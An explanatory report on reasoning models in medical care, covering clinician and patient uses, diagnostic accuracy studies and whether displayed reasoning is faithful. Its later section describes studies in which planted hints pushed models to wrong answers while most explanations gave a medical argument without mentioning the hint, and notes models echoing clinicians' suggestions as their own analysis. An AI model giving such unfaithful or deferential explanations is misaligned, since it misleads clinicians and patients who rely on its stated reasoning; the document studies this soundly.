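# Reasoning Models in Medical Care: Use by Clinicians and Patients, Safe Interfaces and Responsibility for Errors

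## Reasoning models and the ways they are used in care

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in text before they answer it. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists use them for second opinions on diagnosis and treatment, and members of the public use them to interpret symptoms and test results. The first ones reached the public in September 2024, and they are now part of everyday products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Medical products can be *clinician-facing*, with output that goes to a health professional, or *patient-facing*, with output that goes straight to the patient. The same model can be used in both, and a patient may not notice a mistake that a cardiologist would spot immediately.

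### What a reasoning model does

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one, and it computes each token from all the text before it. When an early version of ChatGPT was asked which of four conditions explained a fever, it began its answer with the first token it produced. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, called its *chain of thought*. In it, the model might name a condition, compare it with a blood result, reject it and consider another. The model then uses all of this text to compute its answer.

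Earlier models could also write out steps if users asked for them in the prompt, but reasoning models are trained differently. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, explain how this was done for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its developers combined further training on examples of reasoning with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. Moëll and colleagues compare the result to the slow, analytical thinking that psychologists distinguish from a doctor's quick intuition. The comparison is useful but easy to take too far, because a model's chain of thought may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

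Models differ in how much of their chain of thought users can see. DeepSeek R1 shows it to users directly. People who use Anthropic's Claude can open a panel above the answer to read a summary, according to the company's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. OpenAI does not give the raw chain of thought even to software developers who build on its models.

Most reasoning models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much intermediate work they do before answering. OpenAI's guide for developers lists levels from none through low, medium and high to max, and puts the length of the reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. More effort takes longer and costs more. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that the setting is only an upper limit in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which may produce no reasoning on prompts they class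 as easy, even at a high setting. The later GPT-6 Astra always reasons.

### A patient with new breathlessness

A 58-year-old woman has been getting short of breath on the stairs for three days. Someone first has to decide how urgently she needs care and where she should get it, which is called *triage*. A doctor then takes a *history*, asking when the trouble began, whether it hurts to breathe in, which medicines she takes and what has happened to her lately. She says that she had a knee operation three weeks ago and that her calf is sore. The doctor uses the history and an examination to draw up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain her symptoms, usually ranked. Hers might be a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, heart failure and anaemia, in that order.

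To narrow the list, the doctor measures the oxygen in her blood, records her heart's electrical activity and orders a CT scan of the arteries in her lungs. The scan shows a clot, which is the final diagnosis. The doctor then proposes a *management plan*, which sets out further tests, treatment and follow-up. In this case, it includes a blood thinner, a decision on whether she can go home and an appointment some weeks later.

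If her case were written out with the facts supplied, it would be a *vignette*, the kind of patient case that researchers use to test clinicians and models. In real cases, the facts emerge gradually. The knee operation comes up only if someone asks about it or finds it in her record, or if she thinks to mention it. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, describe clinical reasoning as a process over time, in which doctors revise the differential, seek missing information and sometimes decide that waiting is safer than acting.

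### Four arrangements

Patil and colleagues argue that the risk of a medical AI system depends on the stakes of the task and on how much the system may do before a human acts. A model can be used in this woman's care in four ways, which differ a good deal in how much the model may do on its own.

The most familiar use is for a clinician to ask the model for an opinion. The doctor types in the patient's age, symptoms and operation, and asks what else could explain the symptoms. This is a form of *clinical decision support*, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Only the doctor sees the output, and the doctor can check it against the patient and the medical record, usually within the few minutes of a visit. One example is ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched in April 2026. It is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners,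 physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists reasoning through differential diagnoses among its common uses. Another is OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, it offers three models that differ mainly in speed: Osler answers in under five seconds, Sackett in about thirty, and Snow takes around five minutes on complicated cases.

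In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) These figures cover AI of every kind, much of it used for paperwork. Some 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

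The most detailed user count is for OpenEvidence. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital found 703,265 clinicians active on it in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. Three of the study's co-authors work for the company, which also supplied the data. By September the service was handling more than 42 million questions a month. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports the company's own claim that 65% of US physicians use it. OpenEvidence left the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, citing the EU's AI Act, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). OpenAI gave a vaguer figure for ChatGPT, telling Optometry Times (2026) and other outlets in April that millions of clinicians worldwide use it every week.

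In the OpenEvidence data, 13.9% of physicians' queries were about diagnosis and 33.1% about treatment and management. Many of the questions fell outside the physician's own field, and about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. Clinicians are supposed to catch the model's errors, but they often consult it because they are dealing with the part of medicine they know least well.

A model can instead check a clinician's work in the background, without being asked. It reads the chart as the doctor fills it in, or goes through old results, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Suppose the woman's CT scan also shows a small spot on the lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in six months. A busy clinic can lose track of that recommendation. Epic, which makes the most widely used electronic health record in the United States, has an assistant called Art that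 can find such imaging follow-ups in the chart, as Patil and colleagues describe. Art is only a partial example, because it mostly does other things, such as drafting notes, and finding an overdue scan is a much narrower task than questioning a diagnosis.

The clinician sees the output here too, but only when the model raises an alert. The time to respond ranges from seconds, if the alert appears as the doctor places an order, to months, in the case of the lung spot. A false alarm is fairly easy to dismiss, but a missed problem is much harder to catch because it produces no alert. A doctor who has come to rely on the alerts may assume that nothing is wrong when none appears. There are few figures on this use. The closest comes from the American Medical Association, which asked physicians about AI that predicts health risks, gaps in care and treatment outcomes. Of those who considered it relevant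 to their practice, 41% already had it or expected to have it by the end of 2026.

In other systems, the patient communicates with the model and a clinician reviews its output. A mild form of this is already common in patient portals, the websites and apps through which patients write to their clinic. The woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee. The model drafts a reply, and a nurse or doctor corrects it and sends it. If the draft overlooks her blood thinner, which ibuprofen makes more dangerous, the reviewer has to notice. Art drafts such replies, as do the agents that OpenAI added in November 2026 to ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and clinics. These agents operate a clinic's record system by clicking and typing as a person would. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes one of OpenAI's test tasks, in which the agent went through a child's fracture notes and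 weight log, drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver, and left them unsent until a clinician signed off. A child's dose depends on weight, so a reviewer who does not open the weight log cannot really tell whether the draft is right. In the American Medical Association's survey, 19% of physicians used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024.

When a model drafts a message, the clinician sees it before the patient does and has as much time to review it as their other messages allow. This protection is weaker when the model talks with the patient directly and the clinician reads the conversation afterwards, because the patient may already have acted on it. The section on supervision describes a study at a Boston clinic and pilots in Utah that have tried versions of this approach.

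Finally, the patient may rely on the model alone. The woman opens ChatGPT at eleven at night and types that she gets out of breath on the stairs. Only she sees the answer, so only she could catch a mistake in it. She can take as long as she likes to consider it, but a clot may need urgent treatment. She may well leave out her knee operation because it seems unrelated to her breathing. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports that the physician Jordan Dale welcomes such use if patients show him the chat, but warns that answers go wrong when patients omit context. To supply more context, OpenAI has let adult users in the United States connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT since July 2026. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using them. This would help with the knee operation if her hospital is supported and the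 record is complete.

Health questions from the public are by far the largest use. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure of 230 million five weeks earlier, and such a steep rise may partly reflect how the company counts. Google's Gemini comes second. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites a January 2026 survey in which 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini. Much of this use happens when there is no one else to ask. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that seven in ten messages in the company's US data come outside clinic hours. Doctors hear about little of this use. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30%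 of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

### Which products run on reasoning models

People often speak of "AI" in medicine as if it were one thing, and the products above do not all run on reasoning models.

| Product | Model | Reasoning model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 at launch | Yes | Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI |
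| Agents in ChatGPT for Healthcare | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | Astra always; Luna unless the developer turns reasoning off | Pennic, UK AISI |
| OpenEvidence | Osler, Sackett and Snow | Unclear | TechTarget |
| Epic's Art | Unclear | Unclear | Patil and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, paid plans | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Yes, though it may skip the reasoning on easy prompts | OpenAI, UK AISI |
| ChatGPT, free plan | GPT-5.5 Instant (July 2026) | Apparently not: OpenAI sets it apart from its "Thinking" models | OpenAI |

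OpenEvidence has a model that takes five minutes to answer. It looks like a reasoning model, but repeated searches could explain the wait equally well. OpenAI has released newer models since July, so the names in the table will soon be out of date.

The free plan deserves the most attention because its users probably make up a large share of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health, and they are the least likely to get a reasoning model. The Decoder's *Over five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* raised the same concern early in 2026, especially about voice mode, which used a lighter model to answer faster. OpenAI has in effect replied that GPT-5.5 Instant now does about as well as its Thinking models on the company's own health tests. If that is also true outside those tests, whether patients get a reasoning model matters less than it used to.

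### What the arrangements leave open

Whether any of this helps the woman on the stairs depends first on how accurate the model is at the right step. A model that identifies the clot when the prompt includes the scan result may do worse before anyone has thought of a scan.

People who work with a generally reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A model may also repeat a clinician's suggestions as if they were its own analysis, which is called *content steering*. A doctor who mentions bronchitis may then get that diagnosis back and count it as a second opinion. The usual answer to both problems is supervision by a clinician, but this takes time, and it is unclear how many drafts one doctor can review in an afternoon before the review becomes a formality.

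OpenAI tells clinicians that they remain responsible for all care decisions. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the clinician met the *standard of care*, the care that a reasonably competent clinician would give in similar circumstances. It is not obvious what that standard requires of a doctor who overruled a model that turned out to be right, or followed one that turned out to be wrong, and it is even less help to a patient who never saw a doctor. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability ranked first.

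## How well reasoning models diagnose, step by step

In April 2026, two research groups in Boston published studies of how well language models diagnose. One group reported that a reasoning model had diagnosed real emergency patients better than experienced doctors. The other reported that all 21 models it tested failed more than 80% of the time at drawing up a differential diagnosis. The two results are compatible, although they seem to conflict.

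### Written cases and emergency patients

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models. Five used written cases and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The sixth used real patients and the finished o1.

The largest set of written cases was 143 accounts of patients who were difficult to diagnose, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as part of a series that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. O1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of the cases and ranked it first in 52%. Two doctors also judged the model's choice of which tests to order next and found it correct in 87.5% of the cases they could score.

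o1-preview's biggest lead came on five cases about management, where its median score was 89%. In an earlier study, doctors with their usual reference sources had scored 34% on the same cases, and doctors who could also consult the older GPT-4 had scored 41%. On six diagnostic cases that have never been released, so no model could have memorised them, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors 74%. That gap was just short of statistical significance, and GPT-4 had already reached 92%. On five cases about estimating probabilities, o1-preview also did only modestly better than GPT-4.

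On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview presented its reasoning much better than attending physicians, the senior doctors on a hospital team, but was not clearly better at spotting dangerous conditions. Two doctors graded how well each response set out its reasoning. The model earned full marks 78 times out of 80, and the attending physicians 28 out of 80. The researchers also counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses on each list, meaning dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly better than the doctors or GPT-4.

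The emergency experiment covered 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, the researchers picked patients at random over two weeks from those whom the emergency room had admitted to a general ward or intensive care. They took each patient's record as it stood at three points. At triage, it held little beyond the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and a nurse's note. The emergency doctor's assessment added an examination, blood results and scan reports. Admission to the ward added another doctor's notes.

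At each point, o1 and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, one of them co-author Adam Rodman, had read each patient's full record, including later visits, to determine the correct diagnosis. They graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. A list counted as a success if it contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

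| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By the time patients were admitted, the lead had shrunk to two, which could easily be due to chance.

Rodman was enthusiastic in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), concluding that the model copes with the messy data of a real emergency room. Six weeks later, Rodman was more careful in an interview with Narang (2026), published as *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* The study shows that good scores on vignettes carry over to real records, but trials are needed to show whether installing a model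 improves anyone's care. Rodman also did not think the study shows that a model could replace a doctor, who examines the patient, hears the hesitation in their voice and phones other people for information. Clinicians had already done that work for the model in the study.

The sample also included only patients ill enough for doctors to admit, so the result doesn't show whether o1 could tell the woman with a clot from the many people whose breathlessness can wait. Making that distinction is most of what triage is for. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, raised a related problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He objected to a press release's claim that the model beat doctors at emergency room decisions, when it only gave second opinions on paper.

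### What counted as a failure

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with online exercises for professionals. For each vignette, a model read the opening facts and answered a question about the differential diagnosis, then moved on to testing, final diagnosis and management as more facts arrived. It received the next facts even if its last answer had been poor, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham.

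The questions ask the reader to select all the answers that apply. Suppose one offered ten conditions that might explain the breathlessness of the woman on the stairs, and the answer key listed four: a clot, pneumonia, heart failure and anaemia. A model would fail if it chose those four and added asthma, or if it left out anaemia. The failure rate is the share of questions a model did not answer perfectly. According to the summary *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, every model failed more than 80% of the differential questions but fewer than 40% of the final-diagnosis questions.

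Accuracy is a more lenient measure than failure rate because it includes credit for partly correct answers. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports accuracy of about 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of questions, so its failure rate is about 40%. If it judges each option correctly 85% of the time, it gets all ten right in only about 20% of questions, and its failure rate is about 80%. Real questions need not have ten options, and real errors tend to cluster, but this is roughly how a final-diagnosis failure rate of up to 0.40 can be consistent with the hospital's figure of more than 90% correct.

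The hospital's announcement made the gap between final diagnosis and differential diagnosis look larger than it is, because it reported success on the first under a lenient measure and failure on the second under a strict one. With partial credit for both, the gap is still large. In the paper's statistical analysis, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions.

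The paper's summary score, PrIME-LLM, also makes the models look less accurate than they are. The score is the area of a pentagon whose corners mark a model's accuracy in five domains. Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest, 0.64. Area grows with the square of accuracy, so a model with 88% accuracy in all five domains would score about 0.77. Most of the information in the score is already in the models' overall accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 90%.

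The vignettes are public, so models may have seen them in training, as the general practitioner Susana Manso García notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026). That would inflate their scores. But Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off. Models such as o1 always reason, while Claude 4.5 Opus answered without reasoning. Even so, models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the summary score, compared with 0.67 for the others. The study probably understates what a doctor would get from the same models with reasoning turned on.

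### Whether the two studies conflict

Brodeur and colleagues checked whether a model's list included the true diagnosis, while Rao and colleagues checked whether the whole list matched an answer key. A model that listed "pneumonia, blood clot, heart failure" for the woman on the stairs would have succeeded in the first study but failed in the second because it left out anaemia.

Both have merit. The emergency doctor mainly needs the clot to be on the list, but a list padded with unlikely conditions leads to needless tests, and a missing condition may be the fatal one. A better score would penalise omissions according to how dangerous they are. The closest measure in either study is the count of cannot-miss diagnoses, on which o1-preview had no clear lead over doctors.

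The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their data. Rao and colleagues write that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their failure rate cannot establish this, because a list fails whether it has one condition too many or one too few. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, told Medical Economics (*Can AI think like a physician?*, 2026) that models still cannot reason from limited information the way a doctor can. But no doctors answered the study's 29 vignettes, and Rao and colleagues disclaim any comparison with clinicians. The emergency study did compare a model with doctors when information was scarcest, and the model did better. It still missed the diagnosis in a third of patients at that stage, so the result does not support using it unsupervised.

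### How the models go wrong

Doctors can learn little from average scores about which mistakes to look out for, such as those that come from habit. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. The questions were meant to provoke what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar feature of a problem triggers a familiar solution even though some plain fact rules it out. Medical texts often link blood thinners to bleeding in the brain, so one question combines a blood thinner with a patient who has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a brain haemorrhage was possible. In another question, the blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. Doctors usually repeat a doubtful reading, and o1 proposed doing so on the forehead with a specialised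 cuff that does not exist. DeepSeek R1 made the same mistake, and the false claim appeared in its chain of thought.

Five doctors averaged 66% on these questions, while the best models scored 52% (DeepSeek R1), 50% (DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1). When the researchers put each question to a model 15 times, its answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right, so asking again would not have revealed the errors. Five doctors is a small group, and all these models are nearly two years old. The questions are deliberately unusual, but they test the ordinary skill of noticing the detail that makes a patient an exception.

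Another kind of error is harder to see because the answer looks good. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult scenarios. Clinicians wrote an ideal answer to each and broke it down into 184 points, weighted from trivial to critical. The models met every point about style and seven of the eight about following instructions, but they met between 32% and 42% of the critical points.

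In one scenario, doctors had admitted a patient with heart failure and were tracking BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. It had fallen from 1240 to 680, evidence that the patient was no longer overloaded with fluid, but all three models missed this and stuck to the admission diagnosis. In another, a patient was taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and the blood pressure drug losartan. Together these can injure the kidneys, which then clear aspirin-like drugs more slowly, and such a drug was poisoning this patient. No model connected the drug combination to the poisoning. A tidy note that omits an inference like this is more dangerous than a muddled one, because a tired doctor has less reason to check it.

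The exact figures deserve less weight than the examples. Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, which partly explains the low scores. They report that all the models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical points, but 33 of those 55 came from a single obstetric scenario. Without it, the share falls from 51% to 31%. They also describe an inversion in which models pass trivial points and fail critical ones, but there were only ten trivial points, and the models did about as badly on moderately important points as on critical ones.

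Models can also reach the right answer by an expensive or impractical route. Succi asked "at what cost" a model reaches a correct final diagnosis, since needless tests cost money and may delay treatment. For one *New England Journal* patient with low phosphate, o1-preview proposed a batch of blood and urine tests, two kinds of PET scan, a whole-body MRI, a bone scan, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy. The doctors who graded its plans judged whether they matched the real work-up or would have helped, but did not consider their price.

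Models also had trouble with practical limits in the study by Ismail and colleagues. In one scenario, a district hospital without vascular surgeons must decide whether to transfer a patient whose main artery has burst. None of the models clearly stated that the team should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops on the way, when survival is very unlikely. The right plan here includes an instruction to do less, which models that give thorough answers tend to leave out.

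Diagnostic systems do seem able to take cost into account. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of clinical experts who work through a case step by step. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Those results come from a simulation in which test results arrive immediately, with no wait for a scanner.

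### Results for models released since the summer

Newer models name the right diagnosis more often, but they still skip steps. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models in September, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each of 333 cases written by clinicians, the model has up to 32 turns to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. But Claude Opus 5 completed only 29.4% of cases in full, and GPT-6 Astra 24.3%, because full completion also meant asking about every required topic and taking every required action.

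This scoring is again all-or-nothing. A typical case required four topics and five actions, and missing any one of the nine meant failing the case. The separate scores for topics and actions are more informative. Claude Opus 5 raised 89.9% of the required topics but took all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 39.3% of cases, compared with 53.2% for the older GPT-5.4, even though GPT-6 Astra's diagnoses were better. A doctor who reads only the final diagnosis cannot tell whether the model skipped a test because it had already worked out the answer or because it guessed and got lucky.

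Having to ask the patient for the facts affects models very differently. GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher when it talked to the patient than when it received a full intake summary, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 34.5 points lower. A hospital that picks a model by its score on complete vignettes could therefore pick the wrong one for conversations with patients.

Another September study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), used 150 synthetic primary-care consultations. Reviewing physicians put 76.7% of Claude Opus 5's test plans and 67.3% of its initial treatments in the best category. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 54.7% and 44.0%. Eight other physicians worked through the same consultations, but the reviewers judged those physicians' answers separately from the general-purpose models' answers, so any comparison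 between these physicians and the models is tentative.

| Study | Models tested | Did doctors answer the same cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview on written cases; o1 and GPT-4o on emergency patients | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others | Yes, five |
| Rao and colleagues | 21, from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 | No |
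| Ismail and colleagues | GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 31, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | No |
| *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a medical system, Doctorina | Yes, eight |

The strongest evidence comparing reasoning models with doctors on real patients concerns a model from 2024, while the evidence on the newest models comes from fictional patients.

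### What a written case leaves out

Whoever writes a vignette does part of the diagnosis by choosing what to include. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) build an argument on this point in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, using the imagined case of a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it began as she lifted a suitcase and reached its worst within seconds, which suggests bleeding around the brain. The model does not ask how the headache began, suggests a tension headache or migraine, and sends her to routine follow-up.

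The model has the necessary knowledge. In a simulation of 1,000 headache consultations cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, models of this kind identified the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time when given a complete history. When the researchers cut the history to 20%, the models recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of consultations, up from 5.2%, and their lists of possible causes did not get longer. A careful doctor who knows less considers more possibilities and sends more people for scans, because missing a bleed is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. In most vignettes, either mistake counts equally as one wrong answer.

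Sivanathan and colleagues argue against triage with little or no clinician involvement, and their argument is weaker when a doctor has taken the history before consulting the model. They also object that clinicians had tidied up the cases on which o1 did well. This is fair for the vignettes, but the emergency records had not been tidied up. Their better point is that a clinician had written even the triage notes, and so had already chosen what information o1 would get.

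Models are especially likely to overlook the physical examination. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) told four models the final diagnosis in 225 published cases and had them ask for the evidence that led to it. Where the case report included a physical examination, the models asked for it only 25% to 42% of the time, compared with 60% to 79% for laboratory tests. These were small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may do better. Vignettes don't test this skill, because they already include findings such as a swollen calf, which someone in a clinic would have to think to look for.

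## What the displayed reasoning does and does not tell a clinician

A model that skips a step in a patient's care can still give a fluent account of how it reached its answer. Doctors are meant to use that account to decide whether to trust the answer, and the US regulator's "independent review" criterion, which a later section covers, assumes that they can. But in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of research on medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) found that most studies measure how often the answer is right, while few examine how the model reached it.

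### What reaches the screen

Suppose the doctor treating the woman on the stairs consults DeepSeek R1, which shows its whole chain of thought. The chain may run to several pages, return to pneumonia twice and include ideas the model later drops. The doctor can check its facts against the patient's record and see whether its final diagnosis matches the one in the answer.

Many products show a summary instead of the full chain. The summary's facts are just as easy to check, but the doctor can't see what it leaves out. If the sore calf was raised and dismissed in the chain, it may not appear in the summary.

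The answer usually includes its own explanation, such as "a clot is likely because she had surgery three weeks ago and her calf is sore". The doctor can confirm the date of the surgery, the state of the calf and the link between surgery and clots. It is harder to confirm that the model reached its answer for those reasons, since that depends on what happened inside the model.

Some tools add citations, so the doctor can check whether the cited paper exists, supports the claim and studied patients like the one being treated. These checks matter because a model can be given the right paper and still answer incorrectly. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) gave five small models 1,000 research questions, each with the abstract that answers it. The highest accuracy was 77.4%.

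A model may also state how confident it is. No one can check "85% confident" on a single patient, because that requires counting how many of a large set of answers marked 85% were right. There is little medical evidence on these scores. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models for a score from 0 to 100 with each answer. In one question, about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini correctly chose a hormone deficiency with a confidence of 85. When the researchers reworded the question in three ways, the model switched to a chromosome disorder for one version, although its confidence changed by only 5 points. The example is suggestive at most, because that version seems to have replaced the jaw and palate findings with "distinct facial features", which loses clinical detail.

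### Faithfulness and the planted hint

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. Doctors write unfaithful explanations too. For example, one might prescribe an antibiotic because the patient insisted, but give the plausible reason "possible bacterial infection" in the notes.

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and then ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

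In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the main medical version of this test, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Chose the option in a wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
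| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues concede that a model that takes a user's flat statement as true is in one sense doing as it is told. It is more worrying that a reader of the ChatGPT-5 or Gemini explanations would have seen a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign that the option came from the user's statement. The researchers searched for mentions of the statement by keyword, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also tested short explanations written on request, which may differ from the reasoning that reasoning models produce before answering.

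*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the chains of thought of 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 general academic questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5%. The last two hints have obvious counterparts in medical records, which contain many specialists' opinions and earlier diagnoses.

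These percentages are uncertain. A second grading method gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same cases. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study but 39% in an earlier one, a difference Young attributes partly to the new study's more explicit hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing from experiments on small models that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

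The difference between the chain and the final answer is large enough to hold despite such doubts. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor who sees only the final answer is therefore less likely to see an outside influence mentioned. Young did not test summaries of the chains, so it is unclear whether they are closer to the chains or to the final answers.

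### What happens when a finding is removed

Researchers can also remove information cited in a model's explanation and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model explain its answer in up to five steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on 150 exam questions with smaller models and found that 23.3% of the clinical concepts a model cited made a difference when removed. Both groups interpret their results as a sign that models often justify an answer after the fact.

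That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because a finding can matter without being indispensable. The woman on the stairs has had an operation and has a sore calf, low oxygen and sudden breathlessness. If someone deleted the sore calf from her notes, a good doctor would still suspect a clot, so by this test the calf would count as irrelevant to the doctor's reasoning. This would also explain what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox in their data: removing a cited concept changed the answer 40% of the time when the model had been wrong, but 21% when it had been right. Right answers often have several clues behind them, so removing one tends to change them less often than it changes wrong answers.

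In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, removing reasoning steps slightly lowered every model's accuracy over all 100 questions. They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that were spoiled, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

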